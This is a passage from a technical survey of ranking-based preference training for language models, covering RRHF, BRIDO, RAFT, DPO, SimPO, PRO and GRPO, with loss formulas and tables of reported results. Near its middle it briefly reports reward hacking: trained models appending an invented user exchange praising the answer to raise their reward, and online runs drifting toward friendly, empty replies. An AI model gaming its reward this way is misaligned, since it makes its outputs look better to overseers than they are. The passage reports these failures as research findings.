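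The references can also be wrong. *BRIDO* (Lee, Goka and Ko, 2025) checked summaries with an automatic test that turns names and other entities in a summary into questions and looks for the same answers in the article. On CNN/DailyMail news articles, the model that BRIO started from scored 80.6, BRIO scored 65.9 and the references scored 48.6. The references are highlights that editors wrote to accompany the articles, so they often contain facts that the article leaves out, such as its author's name. BRIO seems to have learned to add unsupported details too, because it was trained on overlap with the references. The test somewhat exaggerates the gap because it favors summaries that copy the article's wording.

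BRIDO keeps BRIO's loss but ranks each candidate mainly by its overlap with the other candidates:

score(Sᵢ) = [Σ ROUGE(Sᵢ, Sⱼ) + α · ROUGE(Sᵢ, reference)] / (N − 1 + α)

The sum runs over the other N − 1 candidates, and α sets the weight of the reference. When α is 0, the reference has no effect on the ranking, and as α grows, the ranking approaches BRIO's. Lee and colleagues reasoned that a fact from the article should appear in most of the candidates, while invented details would differ between them. A candidate with invented details should therefore have less in common with the rest.

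They used 32 candidates per article and had GPT-4 grade the finished model's summaries for consistency with the article.

| Ranking used in training | Consistency, XSum | Consistency, CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|
| Original BRIO model | 3.68 | 4.45 |
| Reference only, with BRIDO's settings | 3.77 | 4.52 |
| Other candidates only (α = 0) | 3.89 | 4.58 |
| Reference and other candidates, weighted equally (α = 31) | 3.91 | 4.62 |

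Lee and colleagues reported improvements over BRIO of 6.25% and 3.82% by comparing the last row with the first, but some of that gain came from other changes to the training settings. Comparing the last row with the second isolates the effect of the ranking and gives gains of about 3.7% and 2.2%. They also chose their settings using the same GPT-4 grades that they reported, and they did no human evaluation.

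Agreement among candidates is weak evidence of accuracy when they all come from one model, because an error the model usually makes will appear in most of them. ROUGE also gives every word equal weight. A summary with the wrong death toll may differ from the others by one word, while an accurate summary with unusual phrasing may differ by ten, so the accurate one can rank lower.

### Tests of correctness

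For mathematics and programming, software can often check the response. Wang, Li and colleagues ranked solutions to reasoning problems by whether they reached the right answer. Unit tests show whether a program fails to compile, crashes, gives a wrong result or passes, and developers can rank these outcomes from worst to best. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) describes several systems that train on such results. One of them, PanGu-Coder2, adapted RRHF to rank programs by a combination of test results and feedback from a teacher model. On HumanEval, a standard set of short Python tasks, it solved 62.2% on the first attempt, which was a strong score for an open model in 2023.

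Tests take little compute to run and, unlike a reward model, do not score confident or friendly prose higher. Their errors come from what they do not check. A program can pass an incomplete set of tests and still be wrong, and a solution can reach the right number through bad reasoning.

Tests also produce many ties. If all eight responses to a problem are correct, or all eight are wrong, a test can't rank them and RRHF has no pairs to train on. As models improve, all eight responses are correct on more problems, which is why Hiss and colleagues ranked correct answers by signs of quality instead. Unit tests also can't show which of two replies to a grieving user is kinder.

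### Model size and community votes

Geng and colleagues ranked responses without judging them, by assuming that a larger model's response is better than a smaller one's. They kept Tülu 3's prompts and starting model but discarded GPT-4o's scores and the responses from large models. For every prompt, they paired a response from the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 with one from the 1.5-billion-parameter version and marked the first as better. DPO training on these pairs matched Tülu 3's average on 11 benchmarks, although the 3-billion-parameter model was no stronger than the 8-billion-parameter model they were training.

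The rule is wrong whenever the smaller model gives the better answer, but it works because it is right on average and its errors are not systematic. In a smaller experiment, Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own responses to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. The model's average score on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. When they reversed the preference, it fell from 63.9 to 63.2.

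This signal may suit RRHF less well than DPO, which has no SFT term. In another experiment, Geng and colleagues used pairs in which both responses came from models weaker than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. DPO raised that model's average from 63.9 to 64.5, but SFT on the better responses lowered it to 56.1. RRHF would also learn from the comparison, but its SFT term would train the model to imitate the better response in each pair, which was harmful here. One remedy would be to put a response from the policy itself or from a stronger model at the top of each list.

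Votes on question-and-answer websites can also help supply the ranking. *Self-supervised Attribute-aware Dynamic Preference Ranking Alignment* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) ranks answers from the Stack Exchange forums by two attributes, their similarity in meaning to the question and their votes, adjusted for age because older answers have had longer to collect them. For each pair of answers, the method multiplies the differences in the two attributes. It then repeatedly takes the pair with the largest product and gives the next place in the ranking to whichever answer is closer in meaning to the question.

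Yang and colleagues call this self-supervised because nobody labels pairs for training. But the votes are still human judgments, which people gave for a different purpose. Removing the votes lowered the method's main score from 34.8% to 29.4%, a larger drop than removing similarity caused.

That score measures how often a model's answer is closer in meaning to the top-ranked community answer than to the others. In the main comparison, which used Llama-2-7B on programming questions, the new method scored 36.6%, RRHF 33.0%, DPO 25.0% and SLiC 24.6%. The test had only 276 questions, so the lead over RRHF is about ten questions. RRHF's answers shared slightly more wording with the reference answers than the new method's did. Yang and colleagues changed the loss as well as the ranking, so the comparison does not show how much their ranking contributed. They didn't check whether the answers were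 factually correct. Developers would also have to choose attributes by hand for each new kind of site.

### What an order discards

Most of these signals provide more than an order. Reward models give scores, pairwise rankers give probabilities and websites give vote counts, but RRHF uses only the order. Liu, Qin and colleagues illustrate the lost information with two lists of three responses, each response labelled with its average probability of winning a comparison. The labels are 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 in the first list and 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 in the second. RRHF's ranking term is the same for both lists, even though the best response wins almost every time in the first and the order is little better than chance in the second.

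A ranking also doesn't show whether the whole list is good or bad. The labels in this example don't either, because win probabilities within a list average about 0.5 whatever its quality. Only an absolute score could distinguish a list of three excellent answers from three poor ones.

A ranking also doesn't indicate how far a model should move toward the preferred response. Geng and colleagues showed this using the number of bold section headings in a response. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct used 5.9 headings on average. After they trained it with DPO to prefer responses with three headings to responses with two, it produced 81, making almost every word a heading. SFT on the three-heading responses instead lowered the number to 4.4. RRHF might overshoot less because its ranking term drops to zero once a pair is in the right order, but the ranking still doesn't specify that three headings are enough.

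The main argument for using only the order of the reward scores is that their values are often unreliable. One reward model may give three responses 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 while another gives them 9, 4 and 1 simply because it uses a wider scale. A reward model may also add two points to every answer to one question but not to another for no good reason, because only score differences within a prompt affect its training. Ranking responses within each prompt removes both problems, and Yuan and colleagues argued that comparisons are also easier to learn than absolute values.

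AI judges have a similar problem. In Wombat's evaluation, its score on the same 80 questions depended heavily on the model it was compared with. It scored 616 against Alpaca and 548 against ChatGPT.

Liu, Qin and colleagues compared a squared-error loss, which pulls each response's score towards its label, with a pairwise hinge loss, which uses only the order of the labels. On the Reddit task, the squared-error loss gave a win rate of 49.4% over the reference summaries, and the hinge loss gave 87.2% on the same data. On the helpfulness part of HH, the win rates were 57.6% and 89.7%. The squared-error loss probably did worse because every response's score in their setup started at zero while the labels were between 0 and 1, so it raised the probability of bad responses as well as good ones.

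A ranking loss can also use the size of the differences between candidates. Like Hiss and colleagues' variant of RRHF, Liu, Qin and colleagues' own method learns from the order but weights each pair partly by the difference between the pair's labels. It did best on both tasks, with 90.6% and 92.6%. BRIDO's best settings on both of its datasets made the required margin between two candidates proportional to their difference in score, not to the number of places between them in the ranking.

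The benefit depends on whether the differences are meaningful. When people supply only a ranking, the numbers have to be made up. Liu, Qin and colleagues derived labels from human rankings of three responses per conversation. The labels were always 0.83, 0.50 and 0.17, however close the responses were. Their method still beat an unweighted pairwise loss, by 27.1% to 25.5%, but on 155 test prompts that is a difference of two or three prompts.

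### Preserving an order of next tokens

A ranking loss can also rank single tokens instead of whole responses. SFT can disrupt the model's preferences among the tokens that the example does not use, including useful preferences from pretraining. *Beyond Distribution Matching* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds a ranking term to SFT to protect those preferences. The ranking comes from a teacher, which is a frozen copy of the starting model.

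At each position in the training text, they take the teacher's ten most probable tokens other than the correct one, which make up to 45 pairs. For each pair the margin Δ is the logarithm of how many times more probable the first token is than the second, and the penalty is:

max(0, ρ · Δ_teacher − Δ_policy)

Suppose the teacher gives "large" 7.4 times the probability of "round", a margin of 2.0, and SFT shrinks the ratio to 1.6, a margin of 0.5. With ρ at 1, the penalty is 1.5. With ρ at 0, there is no penalty, because only the order counts and "large" is still ahead. Neither setting penalizes the policy for widening a margin.

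Wang, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on UltraFeedback, a collection of chat responses, and measured how often it solved mathematics and programming problems on the first attempt.

| Training | Average over three benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 46.6% |
| SFT | 38.9% |
| SFT, preserving the order only (ρ = 0) | 49.1% |
| SFT, matching the teacher's probabilities | 53.1% |
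| SFT, preserving order and margins (ρ = 1) | 57.9% |

The order alone was enough to undo the damage from SFT and accounted for about half of the method's total gain over SFT, with the margins accounting for the rest. The numbers behind the margins are more trustworthy than a reward model's because they are probabilities from the policy's initial model, on the same scale as the policy's own. Matching the margins exactly did worse than treating them as minimums, perhaps because it also penalized the policy for becoming more certain.

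The signal takes little compute to produce, since the teacher processes the training text once and developers store the results. But it preserves the starting model's mistakes along with its knowledge, and it contains no information about which responses people prefer. On six further models of at most 4 billion parameters, preserving margins beat matching probabilities in 18 of 24 comparisons. The gains were consistent for code but less so for mathematics, where two of the models did worse on the harder benchmark.

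## How the choice of candidate responses limits the result

A ranking signal can only order the responses it is given, and RRHF trains the policy to imitate the best of them, even if that response is poor. Yuan and colleagues tested many ways of collecting candidates and concluded that the quality of the candidates largely determines how well RRHF works.

### Candidates in the RRHF experiments

Yuan and colleagues tried three ways of generating the starting model's four responses to each HH prompt. Ordinary beam search returns the four most probable responses it finds, which tend to be nearly identical. Diverse beam search makes them less alike by penalizing each response for using the same tokens as the others. Top-p sampling picks tokens at random according to their probability. It usually discards the least probable tokens first, but the setting used here kept them all.

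The table shows average rewards when Alpaca was the starting model. Before training, its own average was −1.18.

| Candidates for each prompt | All candidates | Best candidate per prompt | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dataset replies | −1.50 | −1.28 | −1.31 |
| Four from diverse beam search | −1.21 | −1.02 | −1.08 |
| Four from beam search, two dataset replies | −1.31 | −1.00 | −1.03 |
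| Four from diverse beam search, two dataset replies | −1.30 | −0.95 | −1.02 |

In each row, the trained model's reward is slightly below the best candidates' average. The second and fourth rows suggest that the best candidate matters more than the typical one. Adding the dataset replies lowered the candidates' average reward from −1.21 to −1.30 but raised the best candidates' average from −1.02 to −0.95, and the trained model improved. The dataset replies were usually worse than Alpaca's drafts, but on some prompts one of them was the best candidate.

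After RRHF training on only the dataset's two replies per prompt, Alpaca, LLaMA and Alpaca-sft all scored −1.31. Alpaca-sft is a version of Alpaca already fine-tuned on the chosen replies. The training made Alpaca worse but improved LLaMA and Alpaca-sft, which had started much lower, at −1.89 and −1.46. The starting model still matters when it supplies candidates. LLaMA's own drafts were so weak that adding four of them, generated with diverse beam search, to the dataset replies left LLaMA at −1.34.

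Small differences between sampling methods mean little, because three runs with diverse beam search gave rewards from −1.01 to −1.05. Top-p sampling did somewhat better, at −0.96.

### RRHF as best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling doesn't require training the policy. A developer draws n responses to a user's request, scores them with a reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. With four responses per request, Alpaca without RRHF training earned an average reward of −0.97. After RRHF training, it averaged between −1.03 and −0.96 with a single response. RRHF therefore moved most of the computation in best-of-n from every request to a single round of training.

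Yuan and colleagues therefore described RRHF's objective as learning from best-of-n sampling. The pattern in their results is:

average reward of the trained policy ≈ average over prompts of [maxᵢ R(x, yᵢ)]

Here R is the reward, and the maximum selects the best candidate for each prompt. The paper's printed equation puts the maximum outside the average, which selects the source of candidates with the highest average reward. The difference can be large. Suppose one source earns rewards of 1 and 0 on two prompts, while another earns 0 and 1. Each source averages 0.5, so the printed equation gives 0.5, but choosing the better response to each prompt gives an average of 1.

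The printed formula puts the maximum outside the average, which doesn't fit the results. Alpaca's diverse responses had an average reward of −1.21 and the dataset's chosen responses averaged −1.24, so the best single source probably averaged about −1.2, but the trained model reached −1.02. Yuan and colleagues also wrote that the trained policy should get a higher reward than any of its sources, which is possible only if the maximum is inside the average.

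Even the corrected formula describes a tendency, and the best candidates' average isn't a strict upper limit. Alpaca-sft trained on beam search candidates scored −1.14, just above its best candidates' average of −1.15. The formula is also subject to the reward model's mistakes, because the "best" candidate is the one with the highest score. A reply that the reward model overrates can rank first among the candidates, and the policy then learns to copy it.

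### Ranking or copying the best response

If the result depends mainly on the best candidate, SFT on that response might be enough. Three studies compared this with a ranking loss, and their results for RRHF conflict. In *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA on HH with RRHF, DPO and their own listwise method, PRO. They used the original pairs and also lists of three, made by adding one response from Alpaca or ChatGPT to each pair.

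| Study and candidates | Measure | SFT on the best response | Ranking loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, six per prompt | Average reward | −1.14 | RRHF −1.03 |
| Song and colleagues, original pairs | Reward score | 48.8 | RRHF 52.3, DPO 52.8, PRO 55.4 |
| Song and colleagues, Alpaca added | Reward score | 57.7 | RRHF 55.4, DPO 59.3, PRO 58.7 |
| Song and colleagues, ChatGPT added | Reward score | 63.8 | RRHF 63.1, DPO 64.1, PRO 68.0 |
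| Zhao and colleagues, eight summaries | Win rate over references | 65.4% | SLiC-HF 85.5% |

Numbers are comparable only within a row. Song and colleagues ranked the longer lists with one reward model and graded the results with another, which is an advantage over the RRHF ablation. In each of the other two studies, the same model ranked the training candidates and graded the results. However, human raters in Zhao and colleagues' study also preferred SLiC-HF's summaries, even among summaries of similar length.

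Song and colleagues' three rows suggest that a ranking loss helps most when the best candidate response is mediocre. The better reply in the original pairs often was, and learning from the comparison gave RRHF a clear lead over SFT, which only copies the better reply. After they added responses from Alpaca or ChatGPT, both better assistants than untrained LLaMA, the best response was more often worth copying, and SFT overtook RRHF. The large gain in SLiC-HF fits this explanation. Its policy wrote all eight candidates, so copying the best one reinforced something it could already write, while the ranking loss also made the worse summaries less likely.

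Differences between the losses may matter too. SLiC-HF requires the better summary's total log-probability to exceed the worse one's by 1, which makes the better summary about 2.7 times as likely. RRHF's ranking term has no further effect once the better response is ahead. Song and colleagues attributed RRHF's weaker results on longer lists to splitting the ranking into pairs, arguing that this misses differences across the whole list. That can't be the full explanation, because DPO also compares two responses at a time and did slightly better than PRO on the lists with Alpaca.

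Most of PRO's benefit came from contrasting the best response with the rest. When Song and colleagues removed the comparison between the two lower-ranked responses, PRO's score fell by only 0.6 points on the Alpaca lists and 0.2 on the ChatGPT lists.

*RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) trains the model only to copy the best response. Each round samples K responses to each of 2,048 prompts from the current model, keeps the response with the highest reward for each prompt, and applies SFT to those responses. The next round starts from the resulting model. With K = 32, the average reward of a LLaMA model already fine-tuned on HH's chosen replies rose from 0.77 to 2.33, converging after 10 to 12 rounds.

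Dong and colleagues' best PPO runs reached 2.08 and 2.16. The comparison somewhat favors RAFT, because they lacked the memory to train more than a small set of added weights with PPO, while RAFT updated the whole model. Still, the result weakens Yuan and colleagues' claim that a ranking loss is necessary. A ranking loss may improve a model more with the same set of candidates, but repeatedly training the model to copy the best candidates can also produce a large improvement.

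RAFT also shows that a trained model can end up well below its best candidates. When Dong and colleagues sampled eight responses per prompt at a temperature of 0.7, which makes a model favor its more probable tokens, the best responses averaged 3.41 at the start, but the final model averaged only 2.20 after many rounds. At a temperature of 1.0, which gives more varied text, the two averages were closer, at 2.48 and 2.14. RRHF's model may have come close to its best candidates partly because there was little to gain, since Alpaca's best candidates averaged only 0.23 more than Alpaca itself.

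### How many candidates, and how different

Extra samples from one model bring diminishing returns. If all the responses a model might write to a prompt are lined up by reward, the best of n random draws falls on average n/(n + 1) of the way up the line. That is 80% for four draws, 89% for eight and 98% for 64. Dong and colleagues give a limit on the reward itself:

average reward of the best of K ≤ average reward of one response + √(½ B² ln K)

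B is the width of the range that rewards can take. Going from 8 responses to 16 raises the possible gain over a single response by 15%, and going from 32 to 64 raises it by 10%.

The benefit of sampling more candidates depends on the setup. RAFT's final reward rose from 2.18 with 8 responses to 2.25 with 16 and 2.33 with 32, so each doubling helped by about the same amount, while training time rose from five hours to seven. SLiC-HF's win rate rose only from 86.2% to 86.4% when the number of candidates increased from 8 to 64. Replacing its 770-million-parameter policy with an 11-billion-parameter one, which also wrote better candidates, raised the win rate to 96.1%.

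Liu, Qin and colleagues varied the number of candidate responses per list on the same Reddit summarization task. Most ranking losses did better with more than two candidates, but only their own weighted loss kept improving reliably as the lists grew. A plausible reason is that a long list from one model contains many pairs of nearly equal quality. Their loss gives these pairs little weight, while a loss that treats all pairs equally draws much of its training signal from them.

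A new source of candidates can be more useful than further samples from an old one. Song and colleagues extended HH's pairs to lists of up to five, using Alpaca, ChatGPT and Curie, an older and weaker OpenAI model. They found that:

- One extra response from Alpaca helped PRO, but a second and third added little.
- Each extra response from ChatGPT continued to help.
- One response from Curie and one from Alpaca worked better than two from Alpaca, although Curie's responses were worse on average.
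- One response from each of the three models came close to three from ChatGPT.

Song and colleagues attributed the Curie result to variety, since a different kind of bad response gives the policy another example of what to avoid. However, their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of list length, because they set the weight of PRO's SFT term to 0.05 × (length − 1)², which rises from 0.05 for a pair to 0.8 for a list of five. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from training the policy more heavily to copy a better top response.

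A stronger model's responses help even without a ranking loss. Dong and colleagues used RAFT to train GPT-Neo, a 2.7-billion-parameter model with an initial reward of −1.23. Training on its own best responses raised the reward to 0.21, while training on the best responses from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA raised it to 0.74. This approach requires a stronger model, which a developer training the strongest model available does not have.

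### Several rounds of sampling

Developers can raise the limit without a stronger model by sampling new candidate responses from the policy after it has improved. Yuan and colleagues ran RRHF for three rounds, each with a new set of diverse candidates.

| Round | Best candidate per prompt | Trained model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.95 | −1.02 | 0.07 |
| 2 | −0.77 | −0.96 | 0.19 |
| 3 | −0.65 | −0.94 | 0.29 |

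The candidates' rewards rose much more than the trained model's, probably in part because Yuan and colleagues measured the two differently. Some of their models learned to continue past the end of a reply and write an imaginary exchange in which the user confirms that the answer was harmless and helpful, which raised the reward. Yuan and colleagues removed this extra text from the trained model's replies during testing, but not from the training candidates. So the rising rewards of later candidates may reflect more of these imaginary exchanges and less real improvement.

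Human raters saw a modest benefit from the second round. They preferred the second-round model to the first-round model in 10 of 100 comparisons and rated the other 90 as ties.

### Why online sampling needs a restraint

With online sampling, as the policy improves, it can produce better candidates, which then become new targets. The same loop amplifies the reward model's errors, because any overrated response can rank first among its candidates, become more likely and appear more often in the next set of samples. This led Yuan and colleagues' online run to produce friendly, empty replies. A KL penalty with a coefficient of only 0.01 restored sensible answers. With the penalty, online sampling achieved a higher reward than PPO (−0.86 against −1.03), but training took about 30 hours, at least five times as long as offline training.

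Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, investigated a related failure. They began with SimPO, a 2024 method that scores responses by length-normalized log-probability, as RRHF does, and has no reference model. They showed that the core of SimPO's loss follows from a type of reinforcement learning that rewards a policy for randomness, or entropy, as well as for good responses. SimPO's length normalization and margin are practical additions. They then ran this kind of reinforcement learning online, with the following reward for a response of n tokens:

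total reward = r(x, y) − (β / n) · log π(y | x)

The second term is a bonus that grows as the policy's probability for the response falls. Çağatan and Akgün trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summarization. At a learning rate that suits training with a KL penalty, all three began to exploit the reward model. Lower rates kept the smallest and largest models stable, but the 1-billion-parameter model did about as well with the bonus set to zero. The 2.8-billion-parameter model did not improve on its SFT starting point at any setting they tried.

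They explain the failures by how the KL penalty and the entropy bonus respond when a policy drifts. The KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from the reference model, which pulls it back. The entropy bonus has no fixed reference, so it doesn't pull the policy back. In offline training, the fixed responses and SimPO's fixed margin seem to provide some of the missing restraint.

This evidence is only indirect for RRHF, because Çağatan and Akgün tested an entropy bonus rather than an online ranking loss, and ran each setting only once. Still, it supports the view that offline RRHF is stable because its candidates are fixed.

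### GRPO and the size of the reward

Online sampling is safer when the reward is hard to exploit, such as a check of whether a math answer is correct. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) compared offline and online versions of SFT on correct solutions, using a 1.3-billion-parameter model. The starting model generated all the solutions in the offline version, while the current policy generated them in the online version. The two performed about equally well early in training, when the policy still resembled the starting model, but the online version later performed clearly better.

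The same researchers introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an online method that compares several responses to one prompt, as RRHF does. It draws a group of responses from the current policy and converts each reward r into an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes every token in a response more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and clipping like PPO's limits each update. The group's average replaces PPO's value model as the baseline, so there is one fewer large model to train and store.

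The example from RRHF's loss shows the difference. Responses A, B and C have rewards of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, and the policy wrongly scores B above A. The last column shows what happens if B's reward is 0.89 instead.

| Response | RRHF's ranking term | GRPO advantage | GRPO advantage if B's reward is 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Raises its score | 1.31 | 0.72 |
| B | Lowers its score | −0.20 | 0.69 |
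| C | No effect | −1.11 | −1.41 |

When B is almost as good as A, GRPO raises the probability of both, whereas RRHF's ranking term still pushes B down. The policy already ranks C last, so RRHF does not push it down further, but GRPO does. Like a ranking, GRPO's advantages stay the same if the reward model adds two points to every reward in the group or multiplies them all by ten.

With a pass-or-fail test, the gaps between rewards contain no extra information. If two of eight solutions are correct, GRPO gives each correct one an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, the group's rewards provide no training signal for GRPO, and RRHF has no pairs to train on.

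Lambert notes that GRPO is often run with many more samples per prompt than PPO because each response's advantage depends entirely on its group. *DeepSeekMath* used a group size of 64. GRPO outperformed online SFT trained on correct solutions, which DeepSeek's researchers credited to GRPO using the size of rewards and penalizing bad responses. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two changes, and GRPO also used a trained reward model, while the SFT version simply checked the answer.

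GRPO raised the share of problems a 7-billion-parameter model solved from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. When DeepSeek's researchers drew several answers to each problem, they found that GRPO had made the most common answer correct more often but had not increased the share of problems with at least one correct answer. In that experiment, even online training mainly made the policy more consistent at finding solutions the starting model could already reach. The researchers suspected that their ordinary sampling method and familiar training questions were partly responsible.

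### Online training from order alone

GRPO needs several attempts from the same starting point. Repeating the starting point is easy for a math problem but hard for an AI agent investigating a fault in a live computer system, which may change with every attempt. In *Follow the Winners*, de Vries, Lawrence and Dai (2026) propose a method that does not need this repetition and uses only the order of the rewards. It stores recent attempts, draws small random batches from them, and applies SFT to the top few in each batch. RAFT is a special case that keeps only the best of all the responses to one prompt.

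On questions that required a search tool, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way gave exactly the right answer 35.5% of the time, compared with 33.6% for GRPO and 32.5% for PPO in earlier published results. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the method performed about as well as GRPO and PPO when it kept the best one or two attempts out of five.

When three out of every five attempts were kept, the success rate peaked at around 40% and then collapsed. Attempts at Sokoban either succeed or fail, so a batch with fewer than three successes fills the remaining places with failures, which the model then copies. If 40% of stored attempts are successful, 68% of batches have fewer than three successes. Only 8% have none, so keeping just the best attempt is much safer.

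The order of rewards can also mislead when rewards are noisy. Suppose one action always earns about 10, while another averages zero but varies by thousands. The second wins nearly half of their comparisons, so a method that counts only wins treats the two as almost equal. In a simple simulation of this kind, de Vries and colleagues found that DPO and their own method stopped finding the better action as the noise grew, while GRPO still found it, provided they lowered the learning rate. But when rewards included rare, enormous values, GRPO became unstable and the methods based on order did not.

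By the end of 2024, GRPO was being used beyond mathematics. DeepSeek used it with a KL penalty to train its general-purpose V3 model (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024)). In 2026 de Vries and colleagues described GRPO-style methods as a frequent choice for training agents without a value model. These reports do not establish which algorithms Anthropic, Google or OpenAI use for their current models.

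Some recent work also drops the KL penalty. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) does so when training models that use tools to solve math problems, and it checks answers with fixed rules. It therefore needs neither a reference model nor a reward model, which leaves the policy as the only model the training algorithm requires, as in offline RRHF.

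## Other ranking losses for the same data

Many other losses can train a policy on the same kind of data as RRHF, prompts with ranked responses. The best known are SLiC-HF, DPO, SimPO, PRO and LiPO-λ. They differ from RRHF in how they score responses, how they penalize a gap between two scores, and whether they use a reference model or an SFT term.

| Method | Score | Margin | Reference model | SFT term | Push on a pair already in order |
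|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF | Average log-probability per token | No | No | Yes | None |
| SLiC-HF | Total log-probability | Yes | No | Yes | Full until the margin is met, then none |
| DPO | Log-ratio to the reference model | No | Yes | No | Fades but never reaches zero |
| SimPO | Average log-probability per token | Yes | No | No | Fades but never reaches zero |
| PRO | Average log-probability per token | No | No | Yes | Fades but never reaches zero |
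| LiPO-λ | Log-ratio to the reference model | No | Yes | No | Fades, and depends on the pair's weight |

### SLiC-HF

SLiC-HF is RRHF's closest relative. For a better response y⁺ and a worse response y⁻, its loss is:

max(0, m − log P(y⁺ | x) + log P(y⁻ | x)) − w · log P(y_target | x)

The first part is a hinge with a margin m, which Zhao and colleagues set to 1 for every pair, whereas BRIO's margin grows with the distance between two candidates in the ranking. The second part is an SFT term with weight w, whose target can be a human-written reference or the best candidate. Zhao and colleagues saw this term as a substitute for a KL penalty because it also keeps the policy near the SFT model but doesn't require a frozen copy of that model. In earlier work on the same loss, a KL penalty performed about as well as the SFT term.

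SLiC-HF doesn't divide log-probability by length, so it suits responses of similar length. Differences in length alone can cause large gaps in total log-probability between chat replies, but much less so between one-paragraph summaries averaging about 24 words.

SLiC-HF also trains on fewer pairs than RRHF. With eight candidates, it uses the seven pairs from the knockout tournament, or eight randomly drawn pairs if a reward model scores the candidates.

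### DPO

DPO's loss comes from the objective that PPO maximizes, which is the reward minus β times the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model. For any given reward, this objective has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best policy is therefore the reference model with its probabilities tilted towards high-reward responses. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it, but rearranging the formula gives the reward in terms of the policy:

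r(x, y) = β · log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β · log Z(x)

Z(x) is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. The Bradley-Terry formula needs only that difference. Substituting it gives the DPO loss:

−log σ(β · log [π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β · log [π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)])

DPO trains the policy as if it were a reward model, with β times the log-ratio as the score. At the start of training the policy and the reference model are identical, so every score is zero and every pair has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, whichever response is more probable under the policy.

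The logistic function weakens the push on a pair as the better response becomes more probable relative to the worse one, but it does so slowly when β is small. With β at 0.1, a common setting, doubling the probability of the better response and halving that of the worse one lowers the loss only from 0.69 to 0.63 and the push from 0.50 to 0.47. For the push to fall to 0.10, the ratio of the better response's probability to the worse one's must grow by a factor of about 3.5 billion. Small changes per token are enough to produce that factor in long responses. If both responses have 100 tokens, each token of the better one needs to become 12% more probable and each token of the worse one 10% less probable.

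DPO can rank two responses correctly by log-ratio even when the policy is more likely to write the worse one. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response A a log-probability of −120 and the other response B −118, and training changes these to −118 and −117. A's log-ratio is 2 and B's is 1, so A has the higher DPO score, but the policy is 2.7 times as likely to write B.

### SimPO and other variants

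Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, objected to this mismatch. The reference model plays no part when the policy writes a response, so they argued that it should not be part of the training score either. Their loss returns to RRHF's score:

−log σ((β/n⁺) · log π(y⁺ | x) − (β/n⁻) · log π(y⁻ | x) − m)

Here n⁺ and n⁻ are the numbers of tokens in the two responses. The loss multiplies RRHF's length-normalized log-probability by β and puts it into DPO's logistic function with a margin m. It has no SFT term.

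Meng and colleagues also tested whether the division by length matters. When they removed it from SimPO, the model wrote longer and worse responses.

The SimPO paper recommends a β between 2 and 2.5 and a margin between 0.5 and 1.5. With β at 2 and the margin at 1, the push on a pair is at half its maximum when the better response leads by 0.5 in average log-probability, which makes its typical token about 1.65 times as probable as the worse response's. A hinge loss would stop pushing at its margin, but SimPO keeps pushing beyond that point with decreasing strength. As the margin was increased, the model's responses improved at first and then got worse.

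SimPO's developers trained on one pair per prompt. In their experiments with instruction-tuned models, they sampled five responses, scored them, and kept only the highest and the lowest. In the three-response example, this selection would keep A and C, which the policy already ranks in the right order, and drop B, which the policy wrongly ranks first.

Meng and colleagues also compared SimPO with several losses that recombine the same parts. CPO puts total log-probabilities into the logistic function and adds an SFT term, so it resembles SLiC-HF with a smoother penalty. IPO sets a target for the difference between two log-ratios and penalizes the squared distance from it. Unlike the losses in the table, IPO therefore reduces that difference when it exceeds the target.

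### The Plackett-Luce model and PRO

PRO replaces pairwise comparisons with a series of picks, the same listwise loss that search engines use. The statistical model behind it is called the Plackett-Luce model. If n responses have scores s₁ to sₙ, listed from best to worst, the probability of picking them in the correct order is:

P(correct order) = ∏ e^(sₖ) / (e^(sₖ) + e^(sₖ₊₁) + … + e^(sₙ)), for k = 1 to n − 1

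PRO's ranking term is the negative logarithm of this probability. Song and colleagues used RRHF's length-normalized log-probabilities as the scores and added an SFT term for the best response. In the example, A, B and C have scores of −1.2, −0.9 and −1.5. The chance of picking A first is 0.32, and the chance of then picking B over C is 0.65. The product is 0.21, so the loss is 1.57.

With a pairwise loss, the best response in a list of eight is compared separately with each of the other seven, so the total gradient on its score can grow with the length of the list. The Plackett-Luce model compares it with all seven at once, and the gradient on its score cannot exceed 1 in magnitude. An equal total gradient lowers the scores of the other seven, mostly those the policy currently scores highest.

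This version ignores how much better one response is than another. Song and colleagues therefore divided each score by a temperature when a reward model was available. When response k is the correct pick, the temperature of each worse response i is:

Tᵢ = 1 / (rₖ − rᵢ)

Response k itself gets the lowest of its rivals' temperatures. Rewards of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 give B a temperature of 2 in the first pick, while A and C get 1.25. The temperatures reduce the downward push on the worse response in every comparison, but most where the rewards are close:

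| Comparison | Difference in reward | Reduction in the push |
|---|---|---|
| A over C | 0.8 | 24% |
| A over B | 0.5 | 45% |
| B over C | 0.3 | 61% |

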